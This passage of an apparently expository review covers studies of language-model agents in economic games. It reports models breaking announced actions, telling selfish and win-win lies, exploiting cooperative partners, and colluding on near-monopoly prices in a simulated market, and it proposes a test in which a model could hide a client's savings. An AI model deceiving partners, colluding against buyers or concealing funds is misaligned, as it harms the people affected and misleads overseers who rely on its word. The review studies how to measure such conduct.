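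Even then, the measure would describe only the investor's side of the trust game. An agent that takes a risk on its partner by checking less may still be unfair when a partner takes a risk on it. The memoryless baseline can still help with scoring trustees. An examiner could tell a model that this is the final round and ask for a return, once with no history and once after nine rounds in which the investor sent everything. If the model returns half only in the second case, it is responding to past trust, because it has no later investments to protect in either case.

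### Plan, announcement and act

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do what they announce. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of each of six games. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose its real action. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. When all five agents ran on the same model, each combination of model and game gave 1,000 individual decisions.

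In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, and a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner gets 5 − 2 = 3, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each gets 10 − 8 = 2. If only one diner orders the expensive dish, that diner gets 10 − 16/5 = 6.8 and the others get 1.8 each. Ordering the expensive dish is better for the individual whatever the others order, so it counts as defection.

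| Model | Announcements broken | Usual order | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | Expensive | 2.00 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 98.4% | Cheap | 2.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | Expensive | 2.00 |

A score based on broken announcements ranks Claude first and Llama last, even though only the Llama agents cooperated. They announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, while the GPT agents almost always ordered the expensive dish. Claude's agents all broke their word in the first round. After that, they mostly announced the expensive dish and ordered it, so they became honest but no more generous. In the terms used earlier for trustees, Claude resembles an open taker, and Llama is generous but leaves misleading evidence.

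A model's payoffs in a group of identical agents don't show how it treats a cooperative partner. When Shi and colleagues placed one Claude agent among four Llama agents, with Claude announcing first, Claude averaged 5.99 and the Llama agents averaged 1.95. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama's cooperation left it open to exploitation, and Claude's honest announcements among its own copies didn't show how much it would gain from more cooperative partners.

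Comparing an agent's private plans with its announcements helps separate intended deception from a change of mind. In the Diner's Dilemma, almost all the announcements that GPT-5.2 and Llama broke contradicted a plan the agent had already written. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where at least one player must give up a small gain to spare the group a large loss, GPT-5.2 broke 29 percent of its announcements but had planned to break fewer than 5 percent of those it broke.

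A plan is only text the model produced, and Shi and colleagues caution that it may not reflect the process behind the choice. Each agent also saw its plan again before the final decision, which probably made the agent more likely to follow it.

The rates at which models break their announcements are weak evidence of their general honesty. In a game that rewards matching the group's effort, GPT-5.2 broke 15 percent of its announcements and Claude broke none, but Claude broke 62 percent in the Volunteer's Dilemma. All the prompts also told the agents to maximise their own outcome, so an agent that defects may be following instructions.

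### Sorting lies by who gains

The companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), classifies each broken announcement by how it would affect the liar and the group if the other players kept their word. A selfish lie helps the liar and harms the group. An altruistic lie helps the group but not the liar, a win-win lie helps the liar without harming the group, and a sabotaging lie helps neither.

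Measuring the group's welfare by total payoff distinguishes GPT-5.2 from Llama, the two models that broke nearly all their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma. If everyone announced the cheap dish and one agent ordered the expensive one, as GPT-5.2 did, the lie would be selfish because it would raise the agent's payoff from 3 to 6.8 and lower the group's total from 15 to 14. If everyone announced the expensive dish and one agent ordered the cheap one, as Llama did, the lie would be altruistic because it would lower the agent's payoff from 2 to −1.8 and raise the total from 10 to 11.

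The calculation can exaggerate the sacrifice, because all five Llama agents usually placed cheap orders and each ended up with 3. It also leaves out honest defection, such as Claude's openly announced expensive orders, which fit no category because they are not lies. A scorer has to record both whether each agent kept its word and what it did to the others.

The companion study covers nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B, in one-round games. On average, the models broke 56.6 percent of their announcements. They told win-win lies in 72.9 percent of the cases where one was possible, compared with 38.4 percent for selfish lies, 27.7 percent for altruistic ones and 19.3 percent for sabotaging ones.

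However, the experimenters assigned the announcements, and a model may be less likely to keep a promise it didn't choose to make. *When Agents Lie* avoids this problem by having agents write their own announcements.

### Prisoner's dilemma ratings for models

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* applies the prisoner's dilemma ratings to language models. The models played against 240 established strategies in games of 50 rounds or of uncertain length, with 20 repetitions of each pairing. The paper reports that the models did about as well as the best of these strategies, and describes the models as nice, quick to retaliate and generous.

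The evidence for language models' moral ratings is too thin to rank the models by prosociality. The paper defines EigenJesus and EigenMoses but gives no values for either, and it names no model version. Its table of cooperation and good-partner ratings lists only 13 strategies, and it is unclear whether the figures describe those strategies or a model playing against them. The comparison with people involved only ten participants. The text says people cooperated more than the model after an opponent changed strategy, but the table gives 62.3 percent for people and 66.8 percent for the model.

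### From the game to other conduct

Lu and colleagues come closest to connecting behaviour in games with behaviour outside them. They trained two new versions of GPT-4o on choices calculated for imaginary players who either cared only about their own payoff or also considered what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The training changed the models' answers about self-driving cars that must choose whom to save, and the prices they set in a simulated market with two sellers.

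The market also shows how a cooperation score can mislead. When the prompt gently encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o, which had cooperated readily in the games, set the highest prices of the three, close to what a monopolist would charge. Like the pairs who lied about their dice, the players gained together at the expense of outsiders, in this case the buyers. The version trained on moral preferences set the lowest prices.

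This is evidence that training on games can change a model's choices in other simulated tasks. It doesn't show that a model that returns half in a trust game will treat a real customer fairly, and none of the other studies tested that either. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates to estimate deception in deployed systems. In their games, the agents could read every payoff in the prompt, and nobody lost real money.

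An examiner could check whether game scores predict behavior outside the game by giving the same model versions a task with the trust game's structure but none of its language. For example, a model could manage a client's budget and have the chance to keep part of an unexpected saving for its own project without reporting it. If the models that return least in the hidden-amount game also report the fewest savings, the game score has some predictive value for that kind of work.
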